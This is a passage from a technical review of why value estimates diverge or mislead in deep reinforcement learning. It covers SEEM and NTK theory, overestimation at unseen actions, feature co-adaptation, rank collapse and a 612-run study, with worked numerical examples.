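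Kumar and colleagues' Proposition 3.2, which gives a level of feature dot products at which TD learning cannot converge, turns out to be a weaker form of the SEEM test. If only the last layer learns, the diagonal entries of A add up to

trace(A) = γ Σ φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′) − Σ ‖φ(s, a)‖²

Under the proposition's condition, this trace is zero or positive. The trace is the sum of A's eigenvalues, so at least one eigenvalue has a real part of zero or more. If the trace is strictly positive, at least one has a positive real part, and Theorem 3 predicts divergence. Kumar and colleagues derive their result using a matrix of the opposite sign, for which positive eigenvalues mean stability.

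Errors can grow even when the eigenvalues have a negative sum. If the eigenvalues are 3 and −10, the pattern of errors with eigenvalue 3 still grows. Similarly, the average feature dot product over the dataset can look harmless while a few transitions drive a feedback loop. SEEM would detect such a loop. It also includes the earlier layers, so it can be positive when the last layer's features show no sign of a problem.

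The two theories have another connection. With gradients for the whole network, the simplified implicit regularizer R that Kumar and colleagues derived is exactly minus the trace of A. If training noise lowers R, as they argue, it raises the trace and moves the network towards self-excitation. Their theory could then describe how a network with almost no TD error drifts into danger, and Yue and colleagues' theory what happens once it gets there. (Neither paper draws this connection. With the missing factor of ½ restored, R no longer matches the trace exactly, but the bootstrapping term still acts in the same direction.)

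Yue and colleagues instead stress how their theory differs from the 2021 one. The 2021 theory needs label noise and a TD error close to zero, which they say is mostly untrue in practice, while theirs needs neither. They see the problem as a fault in how networks without normalization extrapolate. But their theory also makes demanding assumptions.

### What the theory leaves out

The growth laws apply only after what Yue and colleagues call a critical point, where the chosen actions stop changing and the NTK keeps a fixed direction (its values may grow, but their proportions stay the same). They observed both conditions in every D4RL locomotion and maze task they tried, although the networks were far from infinitely wide, and they say the reason is still unknown. We therefore cannot use the theory to predict, before training starts, whether a run will reach a critical point or what SEEM will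 be when it does.

The analysis also omits the averaged target network that most methods use, as the 2019 analysis did. For one transition, it is possible to work out what a delayed target would change. Suppose that training fits the target exactly before each refresh of the copy. The estimate rises by δ, the next pair's value rises by cδ, and after the refresh the new error is γcδ. The error grows if c exceeds 1/γ, which is the same threshold as before, but it grows once per refresh instead of at every update. A copy that follows the network gradually has this threshold too. (This is a derivation from the definitions, with a fixed kernel. With many transitions, the conditions with and without the delay can differ.)

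A delay that only slows the loop could still keep values reasonable until the end of a run. In tests on 10% and 50% of the locomotion data, Yue and colleagues added an averaged target network to a basic method, then a second value network to limit overestimation. Both additions helped prevent divergence and improved the scores. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025), a later kernel work, also leaves out target networks, assumes a fixed dataset and a fixed policy, and treats stability as a condition the network has to meet.

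The last restriction is that the analysis assumes offline data. An agent that keeps acting adds new transitions, which change both matrices in A and, according to Yue and colleagues, disturb the steady kernel direction. New data may break the loop by correcting an overvalued state-action pair directly, but not always in time. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing $|Q|$ Is Not* (2026) recorded average estimates that typically peaked near 180,000 in online agents without normalization. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) addresses the mismatch between standard NTK assumptions and this kind of training, and reports stable, convergent learning under a revised formulation.

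## Is value at unvisited states too high or too low, and by how much?

Whether the estimated value at an unvisited state is too high or too low depends on the slope of the prediction at the edge of the data, on whether rewards are mostly positive or negative, and on the agent's rule of taking the action with the highest estimate. The feedback loop that Yue and colleagues describe enlarges an error but doesn't determine its sign. Many networks that never diverge still misjudge inputs the data doesn't cover, by moderate amounts.

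### One state, three predictions

Suppose that the estimate at the edge of the data is 5, that the true value is 5 both there and at a state two units further out, and that the average training target is 3. (The numbers are invented.)

| Prediction beyond the data | Estimate at distance 2 | Spurious value |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, slope +2 | 9 | +4 |
| Straight line, slope −2 | 1 | −4 |
| Fallback to the training mean | 3 | −2 |

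If the network extrapolates linearly, as Xu and colleagues describe, its value estimate at an unvisited state can be too high or too low. If the estimate instead falls back toward an average, as Kang and colleagues propose, it is too low here only because this state is better than average.

The true value can change with distance too. If it also follows a straight line, then

spurious value = error at the edge + (predicted slope − true slope) × distance

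A prediction that rises by 2 per unit is exactly right if the truth rises by 2 per unit as well. A falling prediction can still be too high. If a robot two units out has fallen over and can earn nothing more, the estimate of 1 in the second row is an overestimate. Falls and crashes should therefore push errors upwards, since the trend inside the data may give no warning of them. (This is an inference from the formula.)

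### Values that start near zero

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, point out that a value network starts with weights centred on zero, so its first estimates are small everywhere. Training then moves the values of recorded actions towards their targets, and the NTK determines how much the values of other actions change as a result. If the targets are positive and an unseen action is only weakly linked to the recorded ones, its value stays closer to zero than theirs.

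As an invented example, suppose that the recorded actions and an unseen action all have the same true value. The table shows the unseen action's final estimate if each update changes it by a fixed fraction of the change in the recorded actions' estimates.

| Movement relative to recorded actions | True value +50 | True value −50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30 (error −20) | −30 (error +20) |
| 1.5 | 75 (error +25) | −75 (error −25) |

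The two columns could describe the same task. If every reward is −0.5 and γ is 0.99, the value is −50. Adding 1 to every reward makes it +50. When episodes never end, this change raises every true value by 100 and doesn't change the best policy, but it reverses the sign of the error in both rows.

Kim and colleagues' method weakens the link between recorded and unsupported actions. They acknowledge that it works best when target values are positive, and they suggest adjusting the rewards if penalties outweigh them.

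Without normalization, a ReLU network can behave like either row. Its NTK grows with distance along a ray, so predictions far from the data can move more than those at the recorded actions. In other directions they can move much less. In the two-unit network from the earlier example of straight-line extrapolation, no update on the training data changes the prediction at x = −3.

### What a maximum does to errors

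When the agent chooses among a few separate actions, picking the highest estimate favours the ones that the network overrates. With continuous actions, the effect can be much larger. A simulated robot's motor commands typically form a box, [−1, 1]^d, with one dimension per motor. Suppose that at some state the estimated value is linear across this box:

Q(s, a) = Q(s, 0) + g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + … + g_d a_d

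The agent can set each motor separately. If gᵢ is positive, the term gᵢaᵢ is largest at aᵢ = 1. If gᵢ is negative, it is largest at aᵢ = −1. Either way the term contributes |gᵢ|, so the highest value in the box is

Q(s, 0) + |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|

and the agent finds it at a corner. Six slopes of size 0.5 put the corner 3 above the centre, whatever their signs. If all actions are in truth equally good and the estimate at the centre is right, the slopes are pure error and the maximum is 3 too high. A slope that is wrongly negative does as much harm as one that is wrongly positive, because the agent pushes that motor the other way.

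An agent that picked its actions at random would make much smaller errors, averaging zero with a typical size of about 0.7. The error at the best-looking corner grows in proportion to the number of motors, while the typical error of a random action grows only with the square root of that number. With 24 motors instead of six, the two errors grow to 12 and 1.4. Kim and colleagues similarly warn that in large action spaces, an upward slope along one dimension can be enough to draw the agent away from the data.

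Bootstrapping then accumulates the excess. Suppose that the slopes add 3 at every next state and that training fits its targets exactly. An error e in the recorded values then has to satisfy e = γ(e + 3), so

e = 3γ/(1 − γ)

which is 27 at γ = 0.9 and 297 at γ = 0.99. The values settle without any self-excitation, but if no reward exceeds 1, an error of 297 is almost three times the largest possible return. (The calculations for the box and for bootstrapping are illustrations, not published results.) The inflated targets can also reinforce the policy's preference for the overrated actions, as *SMAC* points out.

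Taking the maximum over actions cannot correct an error that all the actions at a state share. If the network underestimates every action's value by 5 and the slopes add 3, the highest estimate is still 2 too low. The direction of the bias also depends on whether the agent maximizes or minimizes. In process control, agents often minimize costs, so they choose the lowest estimate, and *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) therefore describes the usual error as underestimation.

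Many agents for continuous control counteract the bias by training two value networks and using the lower estimate. Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, note that this gives an underestimate on average if the two errors are independent noise around the true value. With normally distributed errors of typical size 2, the lower estimate would be about 1.1 too low. They caution that the assumption may fail in complex tasks. Two networks that continue the same upward trend in the same data share that error, and taking the lower estimate leaves most of it in place. (The last point is an inference.)

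### Where the highest-valued actions lie

Kim and colleagues checked how far a search for high values moves away from the data. On four offline datasets, they trained value networks without normalization by offline SARSA, then trained a policy to find the action with the highest estimated value at each state. The table gives the average length of the action vectors as a share of the maximum possible length, so an action at a corner of the action space scores 1. Results are averaged over five runs.

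| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-quality data | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| AntMaze, smallest maze | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| AntMaze, largest maze | 0.81 | 0.98 |

For comparison, actions drawn uniformly from the whole box would score about 0.58. The highest-valued actions were close to the corners in all four cases, as the linear argument predicts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in diverging runs, where the feedback loop could have pushed the actions outwards. The training targets here included no maximum, so the ordinary fit must have sloped upwards towards the border without that feedback.

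However, a border action is not necessarily bad, since driving the motors at full power is sometimes best. The table shows where an agent would look, but not how wrong the estimates are there, because it does not compare them with true values.

Kim and colleagues also offer a toy regression. The target is a cone with its point at the origin,

y = c · √(x₁² + x₂²)

and the training data cover only the disc within 0.5 of the origin. They fitted a three-layer ReLU network with 256 hidden units per layer, using values of c from 1 to 100, and plotted its predictions over the square from −1 to 1 on both axes. Outside the disc, the plain network's predictions rose so high that they call the result catastrophic overestimation.

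The cone itself keeps rising outside the disc, from 0.5c at the edge to about 1.41c at the corners of the square. It is linear along every ray from the origin, so a network that continued each ray in a straight line would match the formula. Kim and colleagues instead want every value outside the disc to stay below the highest value inside, because a network has no data on the true trend there. A corner estimate of 1.41c is far above that limit of 0.5c, and an agent would choose that corner over any state it had data on.

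The toy example is therefore good evidence that a rising trend leads the agent beyond the data, but weak evidence about whether the value estimates there are too high or too low. Papers on offline learning often use "overestimation" without specifying whether they mean "too high to be safe" or "higher than the truth", which are separate claims.

### How feature norm can enter the size

Feature vectors with large norms make large errors possible, but whether an error occurs depends on the last-layer weights. In a hypothetical example, two networks both give a recorded input a value of 1, and the first feature doubles at an unseen input.

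| Features φ | Weights w | Value | Value after the first feature doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | (1, −0.9) | 1 | 11 |
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first network, the value is a small difference between two large contributions, +10 and −9. Training keeps them in balance only on the data. If the second feature doubles instead of the first, the value falls to −8. Large feature norms can therefore produce large errors of either sign.

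Feature length alone does not cause this. A network with features (10, 10) and weights (0.05, 0.05) also gives a value of 1, and doubling its first feature gives 1.5, as in the second row. To judge the risk, one would have to compare the total absolute size of the contributions with their signed sum. These are 19 and 1 in the first row, and 1 and 1 in the second.

These examples show only how feature norm could matter. No published study appears to compare feature norm with the signed error at unsupported inputs. The closest evidence comes from *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024), which collected 1,000 random samples from a task in which a simulated finger spins an object. It then trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method for continuous control, for 25,000 to 100,000 updates without new data.

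Rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value can exceed 100. The estimates started out reasonable and then diverged, even for the recorded state-action pairs. More updates produced larger values, although SAC already takes the lower of two networks' estimates. When Hussing and colleagues added a term that kept the policy close to recorded actions, the divergence became much smaller but did not disappear. Unseen actions were therefore a major cause, though perhaps not the only one. The researchers also suspect the Adam optimizer's momentum.

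They then divided each feature vector by its length, so every input had a feature norm of 1. The divergence stopped, even with 100,000 updates, and the values were about the right size for the rewards the agent earned. This is strong evidence that unrestricted feature length helps values explode. It is weaker evidence about the size of errors at unseen inputs in a stable network, because the reported values were for recorded pairs and the change also alters the gradients in all the earlier layers.

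### Measurements at unseen actions

In a simulator, an experimenter can measure the error in a value estimate by starting from a chosen state and action, running the current policy, and comparing the sum of discounted rewards with the estimate. *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) did this for TD3 on medium-quality Hopper data. Every 5,000 steps during a million steps of training, it sampled ten starting states, let the current policy choose the actions, and compared the average estimate with the average real return.

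TD3 reportedly overestimated value. The measurement has the right sign convention and a real ground truth, but it is taken at starting states, which are probably among the most familiar in the dataset. The errors there come from unseen actions, either at the start or later in the episode, and bootstrapping carries the later errors back to the start.

Voelcker and colleagues made a more detailed comparison while a TD3 agent was learning to make a simulated dog walk. They set aside about 5% of the agent's transitions as a validation set and calculated the network's loss in three ways:

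- on transitions that it had trained on
- on the validation transitions, with the actions the agent had actually taken
- at the same validation states, but with actions from the current policy, after resetting the simulator and running the true dynamics for one step

The loss was higher on the validation transitions than on the training ones, and higher still with the current policy's actions. The second increase is due to the actions alone, because the states are the same. It occurred even though the network's architecture was designed to prevent divergence and the agent used the lower of two estimates.

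However, the loss is the same whether the estimate is above or below its target by the same amount. The target also contains the network's own estimate for the next state, so two values that are wrong in matching ways can produce a small loss. These measurements show that values are less consistent at unseen actions, but not that they are too high.

In a separate comparison of value estimates with returns, Voelcker and colleagues trained the agent with 1, 8 and 16 updates per environment step. Overestimation increased with the number of updates. New data kept arriving, so the values did not diverge permanently, but severe overestimation early in training took a long time to fade.

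They then replaced 5% of each training batch with simulated transitions, in which a learned model of the environment predicted the result of taking the current policy's action in a recorded state. The extra loss on the policy's own actions and the early overestimation both disappeared across the dog and humanoid tasks. When the simulated transitions used random actions instead, performance fell to roughly the level without simulated data.

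The failure of random actions fits the argument about the box, because the most damaging errors lie where the policy searches for high values, and random actions seldom land there. Voelcker and colleagues describe the policy's training as a "quasi-adversarial" search for overestimated values. On humanoid tasks, they also looked for the small changes to the policy's action that most altered the value estimate. For at least part of training, the estimates changed more in networks trained without simulated data than in those trained with it.

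### States are a different case

The training target takes a maximum only over actions. The next state comes from the dataset and isn't selected for having a high estimated value. The value an unvisited next state contributes to the target can therefore be too low as easily as too high, apart from the upward bias of choosing the action with the highest estimated value there.

Selection among states begins when the agent acts on the results. Suppose that two recorded actions, left and right, earn no reward and lead to two unvisited states, each truly worth 10. The network values the left one at 16 and the right one at 4. At γ = 0.9, it learns 14.4 for going left and 3.6 for going right, where both should be 9. The errors at the two states average zero, but the agent always goes left, so the only one it meets is +6. The inflated 14.4 also enters the targets of earlier states. (The example is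 invented.)

Sims and colleagues saw this pattern in their toy world, where the agent ended up moving towards an arbitrary unvisited state. In model-based methods, the policy also decides where the simulated training runs go, so its choice of states can affect training. With a fixed set of recorded transitions, the policy affects which values the targets use, but not which successor states the data contain.

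An agent can also reach unfamiliar states by accident. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains why the resulting mistakes accumulate when a policy learns from recorded examples of good behaviour. At each of an episode's H steps, the agent may enter an unfamiliar state, and after that it may keep making mistakes until the end. The bound on the total error therefore grows with H², so doubling the length of an episode can quadruple it. The agent doesn't reach these states because their value estimates are high, so the estimates could be too high or too low.

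There is still a reason to expect overestimates at such states, because their true value depends on how the agent acts from there on, and agents tend to act badly in unfamiliar situations. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from *Amidar*, a video game in which the player earns points by travelling along every line of a grid. In an editable version of the game, the researchers filled in one line segment before the start. This left the agent at least as close to finishing the level, but its reward fell by a factor of about ten.

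If a network gave both starting positions a value of 100, and the agent really earned 100 from one and 10 from the other, the estimate for the edited position would be 90 too high. This error needs neither a rising slope nor a maximum. It arises because the prediction stays the same while the agent's performance collapses. (The values are invented, and the explanation is an inference.)

Witty and colleagues also define the quantity needed to settle the question, value estimate error, which is the spurious value measured under the agent's own policy. They propose producing test states by letting the agent take several random actions, giving it control partway through a human player's or another agent's game, or editing the game so that it contains a state no policy could have reached.

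Most of the available evidence on unvisited states concerns the size of the error. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, trained value networks on a simple task. An agent moves along a line from −10 to 10, in steps of at most 1, and earns more reward the closer it gets to the right-hand end. The task has only one state variable and one action variable, so they could map the error over every combination of the two, and they did this for datasets of different shapes.

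The errors tended to be small inside the convex hull of the data (the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the data points) and just beyond its edge. They were larger further out. These maps cover states and actions together, unlike the robot experiments, but the task is about as simple as reinforcement learning problems get.

Li and colleagues support the maps with a theorem for networks in the NTK regime. Let x be an unseen input, x₀ the nearest data point, D the distance between them, and m the length of the shorter of the two input vectors. Then

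|Q(x) − Q(x₀)| ≤ C (√(mD) + 2D)

With m = 4, the limit is 1.5C at a distance of 0.25, 4C at a distance of 1 and 12C at a distance of 4. Far from the data, the 2D term dominates and the limit grows linearly with distance, which is consistent with linear extrapolation.

The theorem limits how far the network's own prediction can move, in either direction. To turn it into a limit on the error, one has to add the error at x₀ and the change in the true value between the two points, and the constant C is unknown in practice. The formula also depends on the distance to the nearest data point and not on the convex hull as such. A state in the middle of a large gap in the data can be further from any data point than a state just outside the hull. (These qualifications follow from the formula.)

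For realistic tasks, the most relevant measurement of unseen states is the gap that Voelcker and colleagues found between training and validation transitions. But the validation states came from the same stream of experience as the training states, and many probably had close neighbours in the training data. Sims and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on whether errors are positive or negative, because their value estimates were far beyond any possible return. However, those runs had diverged, and the policy had helped to choose the states. The evidence does not establish that errors are usually positive at states the agent neither trained on nor sought out.

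Some methods assume that values at unvisited states are too high. *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lowers the values of out-of-distribution states during training to avoid overestimating them. Lowering a value by 3 helps if it was 4 too high, but a value that was 4 too low becomes 7 too low, which could steer the agent away from a route it needs.

Li and colleagues removed the data from two small areas on the route through an AntMaze, leaving plenty of data nearby, and three leading offline methods then failed badly. The researchers blame excessive conservatism, since a value network might have estimated values in those areas well enough from the surrounding data.

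## Are co-adapted features a cause of bad values or a by-product?

Bad value estimates and growing feature dot products often appear in the same training runs, so it is unclear whether one causes the other. Kumar and colleagues argued in 2021 that bootstrapping enlarges or aligns the features, and that this co-adaptation then makes the values go wrong. Yue and colleagues attribute both diverging values and degenerate features to the way networks without normalization extrapolate. In Hussing and colleagues' account, the problem starts with overestimated values at unseen actions, and the optimizer causes much of what follows. If either of the last two views is right, a method that only shrinks the dot products does not address the underlying cause.

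Finding both problems in a diverging run settles nothing, because diverging values enlarge the dot products whatever started the divergence. If the values of a three-layer network rise tenfold because all its parameters grow by the same factor, the feature dot products rise about 22-fold. (This is an inference from the scaling result of Yue and colleagues, and it assumes negligible biases.)

To tell a cause from a by-product, an experimenter has to change one factor and hold the other fixed. The two readings then predict different results:

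| Change | Held fixed | If co-adaptation is a cause | If it is a by-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the dot products | Data, update rule, optimizer | Values become more accurate | Values still go wrong |
| Raise the dot products | Current values | Further training ruins the policy sooner | Further training goes on as before |
| Stop the values from growing | Nothing about the features | The policy still decays as dot products rise | The policy stays good |

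If the optimizer is at fault, replacing it should stop both kinds of growth on the same data.

### What the DR3 results can separate

Two findings suggest that co-adapted features are a cause of bad values. The DR3 penalty improved performance on Atari games and in AntMaze. Networks that started from a good checkpoint also got worse as their feature dot products rose, even with CQL, which holds values down.

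The checkpoint runs come close to the last row of the table. Their training loss generally stayed small, and in other Atari runs with the same methods the average value mostly stayed level. The average can stay level even when individual values become wrong. For example, if two actions at a state are worth 10 and 8, and their estimates change from 10 and 8 to 8 and 10, the average is still 9 but the agent now picks the worse action. Something other than co-adaptation could have caused such a swap while the dot products were rising.

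The success of the penalty is also ambiguous, because the feedback account predicts it too. Smaller dot products lower the last layer's contribution to the sum of the eigenvalues behind SEEM, so the penalty should weaken self-excitation. (This is an inference, since neither paper measured SEEM with and without the penalty.)

Yue and colleagues also tried the penalty themselves on diffusion Q-learning, an offline method that trains a diffusion model as its policy, partly to imitate the recorded actions and partly to choose actions with high values. It was a fair test case because the method loses much of what it learns in AntMaze. Its best published scores average 75.4 over six mazes, but when Yue and colleagues reran it, the last ten checkpoints averaged 29.6. In one large maze, the figures were 49.0 and 1.6. When they weakened the imitation term in that maze, the agent did well at first,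 but then its values diverged and its score fell to zero.

The paper reports that a thorough search over the penalty's coefficient produced no substantive gain in stability or performance. The main text gives no scores for these trials, so it is hard to judge how small the effect was.

The result conflicts less with the 2021 gains than it seems to. Kumar and colleagues had improved CQL in the same family of mazes, though on a later version of the datasets, so the task alone doesn't explain the difference. The base method might explain it, because CQL lowers the values of unsupported actions directly, whereas diffusion Q-learning relies on imitation to keep the policy away from them. The 2021 theory also describes a network that has nearly fitted its targets, so it doesn't cover one that is diverging. The penalty may therefore help keep values stable when they are already under control, but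 be unable to stop a feedback loop.

A network could also cut the penalty to a quarter of its value without changing any prediction, by halving every feature and doubling every last-layer weight. (This is an inference; neither paper reports whether trained networks do it.) If one did, a failed trial could mean that the penalty didn't reduce co-adaptation. On balance, the null result is good evidence against the penalty as a general fix for value divergence, but weak evidence against co-adaptation as a cause.

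### The earlier dispute about feature rank

Researchers had already been through a similar argument about the rank of the features. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the features of a batch of state-action pairs into a matrix, one row per pair. The singular values of the matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how strongly the batch uses each independent direction. They defined the effective rank as

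the smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99

where d is the number of features. After an initial period of learning, this number fell steeply on Atari games, simulated robots and small grid worlds. On Atari, only 20 to 100 of 512 possible directions remained in use. Performance generally fell with the rank, even on a dataset four times as large. When agents could collect data, more updates per step of experience made the rank fall earlier and the scores worse.

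Kumar and colleagues called this implicit under-parameterization, because a large network ends up behaving like a small one. They proposed that a network whose features span few directions can no longer fit new targets. In a grid world where they could compute the correct values, they fitted those values with a weighted sum of the learned features. The fitting error rose as the rank of the features fell.

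They attributed the loss of rank to bootstrapping. The rank still fell when they restarted the network from fresh weights before each round of fitting, and when they evaluated a fixed policy. But it did not collapse when they trained on recorded returns instead of bootstrapped targets.

Their analysis explains this by repeated imperfect copying. Each round fits the network to the rewards plus its own previous output, and a fit that stops early reproduces some patterns better than others. As an invented example, suppose that each fit keeps 90% of one pattern and 50% of another, that the rewards contain both equally, and that γ is 0.99. After one round, the first pattern is 1.8 times as strong as the second. If the rounds continue, the strengths approach 0.9/(1 − 0.891) ≈ 8.3 and 0.5/(1 − 0.495) ≈ 1.0, so the first pattern dominates. (The example ignores how states lead to one another.)

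A penalty on the singular values improved offline Atari scores, but Kumar and colleagues didn't claim that rank loss was the only problem. They described it as strongly associated with poor performance.

Two years later, *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether that association holds more widely. In a narrow set of Atari runs, with one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates, networks with higher rank scored better. In a broad set with more models and settings, the relation disappeared and almost reversed. The larger experiments included 12 learning rates and 128 changes to factors such as the activation function, the amount of data and the loss, each trained for 20 million updates.

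Some changes raised the rank without necessarily raising the score. One was an extra loss that teaches the network to match a screen with an altered copy of itself. But rank was strongly correlated with performance for ReLU deep Q-networks after many updates on a fixed dataset, which is close to the offline Atari setting of the 2020 work.

Gulcehre and colleagues also found that the meaning of a low rank depends on the phase of training. In the first phase, the rank falls to a minimum while the network learns simple behaviours. In the second, the network learns the complex behaviours that earn high returns. Sometimes a third phase follows, in which the network loses capacity and performance drops. They concluded that bootstrapping alone is not enough to explain the collapse, contrary to the 2020 reading. Their results rule out rank as a general indicator of a good value network, but a severe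 loss of rank late in training could still do harm.

Rank and co-adaptation are also different quantities. Lengthening all features by the same factor increases their dot products but leaves the rank unchanged, while growth in a single direction changes both. Suppose the singular values are 50, 30, 15 and 5, which gives an effective rank of 4. If the first grows a hundredfold, to 5,000, it makes up 99% of the total and the effective rank falls to 1, although the other three values have not changed. A network whose values grow mainly along one direction would therefore show rank collapse as a by-product.

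The DR3 results support separating the two quantities. The DR3 penalty reduced rank collapse even though it has no term for rank. Adding it to CQL improved the median Atari score by 31.5%, compared with 14.1% for the singular-value penalty. The second figure comes from the 2020 experiments, however, rather than a new side-by-side test. Rank loss therefore looks more like an effect of what DR3 changes than like the original problem.

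### Many updates on little data

Hussing and colleagues approached the question through a failure that others had blamed on overfitting. In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues trained agents for very many updates on a small first batch of experience, a procedure they called priming. The agents then seemed unable to learn from new data. Nikishin and colleagues proposed that this was due to a "primacy bias", in which the network fits its early experience too closely and later experience can't correct it.

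Hussing and colleagues repeated this procedure on a finger-spinning task. Agents given more priming updates took longer to start learning, but they could still learn. The delay came from the networks' values, which had diverged even on the recorded state-action pairs. This differs from overfitting, where a network should be right about the data it has seen and wrong elsewhere. Many agents had to unlearn the diverged values before they could make progress.

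Values also diverged without priming, in five runs on a humanoid task with 32 updates per environment step. The divergence began at arbitrary times, and the training loss rose with it. A bias towards early experience would not explain a divergence that starts late. Hussing and colleagues therefore attribute it to a failure to fit the values at all, which begins when the network overestimates the values of unseen actions.

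They then examined the optimizer, Adam, which scales each step by the gradient's recent size and uses momentum, a running average of recent gradients. To separate the two, they ran the priming updates with SGD plus momentum, which lacks the scaling, and with RMSProp, which has the scaling but no momentum. Divergence almost disappeared with SGD and was larger with RMSProp than with Adam.

This test changes the optimizer and keeps the data, so it is more informative than a correlation. It has two weaknesses. The networks used ELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, because with ReLU units the SGD runs made the policy diverge. Also, SGD may simply have moved the network less far, since Hussing and colleagues note that values can converge very slowly without a modern optimizer. In the theory of Yue and colleagues, both SGD and Adam diverge whenever SEEM is positive, and SGD eventually does so faster.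 The two findings are compatible if SGD had not reached its explosive stage by the end of priming. (That reconciliation is an inference.)

Loss of rank accompanied divergence in these runs. In some, the values crashed from very high to very low, and the effective rank dropped sharply at the same time. Hussing and colleagues plotted three such cases after 75,000 priming updates. Some networks regained rank once new data contradicted their values. Others did not, perhaps because a collapsed policy collected hardly any new data. This suggests that divergence damages the features first, and that only severe damage then prevents learning. But three runs are too few to establish that order.

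Forcing every feature vector to length 1 stopped the values from diverging, but this would be expected whether co-adapted features are a cause or a by-product, because the constraint limits both the dot products and the growth of the values. Divergence was also not the only problem, since even with this fix, resetting the policy network improved results at 32 updates per step, and resetting the value network as well improved them further.

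### A study of 612 runs

*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest study to compare damaged features with growing values. It trained mostly SAC agents on five simulated robots, with 2 to 16 updates per environment step. The value networks were deliberately fragile, with two hidden layers of 2,048 units and no normalization. An automatic guard stopped a run when the training loss passed 10⁸, the average size of the values, |Q|, passed one million, or either stopped being a valid number.

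HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, is the clearest case of damaged features without failure. At 16 updates per step, more than three quarters of the units in the last hidden layer were dormant, and the effective rank had typically fallen by about 69% from its peak. (Bu and colleagues compute rank with an entropy-based formula, which also falls when one direction dominates.) The guard stopped none of these runs. Values stayed in the hundreds, and the median return rose from about 25 to 426 in seven runs followed to 60,000 steps.

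When Bu and colleagues reset the value network every 8,000 steps, the agent did better in all six paired comparisons, with a median return over the last 10,000 steps of 877, against 491 without resets. A reset replaces everything in the network, so the gain can't be attributed specifically to dormant units or lost rank. It does show that even if a collapsed network keeps learning, it may learn less than a fresh one.

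They also continued four HalfCheetah runs to 200,000 steps. In three, average values stayed below about 310 and returns finished at or near their best. In the fourth, values passed 6,000 and the return fell from a best of about 930 to −355. Four runs are too few to show how often values grow and returns fall together.

To see what predicts an explosion, Bu and colleagues used two settings in which otherwise identical agents exploded with some random seeds but not others. At four updates per step, the guard stopped 31 of 64 runs on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, and 11 of 32 on the four-legged Ant by step 80,000. They measured how quickly the logarithm of |Q| rose between steps 5,000 and 15,000, before the guard stopped its first run, which happened after step 33,000.

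This early growth ranked the runs by time to failure with a concordance of 0.78 on Walker2d and 0.98 on Ant. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs that a measure puts in the right order, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The next table gives scores for forecasts of whether the guard would stop a run by step 80,000. These scores also run from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect, and each run's forecast comes from a model fitted on the other runs.

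| Measured at step 15,000 | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth of values | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Rank lost since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The scores for dormant units are below 0.5 because leaving out one run at a time lowers the score of an uninformative measure. Without any fitting, the scores are 0.53 and 0.43, which is about chance.

Dormant units therefore don't predict which run will fail, while lost rank predicts failure about as well as growing values do. Bu and colleagues checked whether values or rank changed first in 24 failed runs, logged every 500 steps. Values departed from their baseline in all 24 runs, and rank did so in 14, typically 500 steps after values. The 95% interval for that delay runs from 500 steps before values to 1,000 steps after, so it doesn't establish which changed first.

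The HalfCheetah results can't separate the two either. Most of the rank loss there happened as learning began, and the later loss was only 5% to 10%. Those runs rule out dormant units and early rank loss as causes of the explosions, but not the later rank loss that accompanies growing values. The paper states this limit and adds that its runs with layer normalization don't resolve it, because normalization changed the values, rank and dormancy together.

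The forecast also partly follows from how failure is defined. The guard stops a run when its training loss is huge, and huge values cause that loss, so early growth predicts more growth. Values on Walker2d still rose a median 122-fold between step 15,000 and the stop, so the forecast is more than a simple extrapolation. But it doesn't predict bad policies. On Walker2d, early growth was almost unrelated to a run's best return, and the stopped runs had a slightly higher median best return than the others (486 against 424). On Ant, where the ranking is nearly perfect, no agent earned a positive return within 80,000 steps.

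Values sometimes fell again after growing, without any intervention. In four Ant runs that reached 200,000 steps, the average value rose to between about 8,000 and 70,000 and then dropped to between 264 and 371, although it was rising again at the end of three of them. Such recoveries were rare among runs whose average value passed 10,000.

The findings have several other limits. At least 67 of the 612 runs repeat or continue others. The concordance was 0.75 on Walker2d runs collected after the researchers had fixed the method. The forecast was indistinguishable from chance with TD3. The guard stopped none of 24 Walker2d runs at 16 updates per step with networks and batches of standard size.

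Bu and colleagues measured rank and dormancy but not feature dot products or feature norms, which is the study's main limitation for the dispute about co-adaptation. A network with mostly dormant units can have large or small feature norms, and the features of its trained and next state-action pairs may or may not be aligned. The study therefore weakens the idea that a collapsed representation makes values explode, but it doesn't test the 2021 claim about dot products.

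### An experiment that could decide

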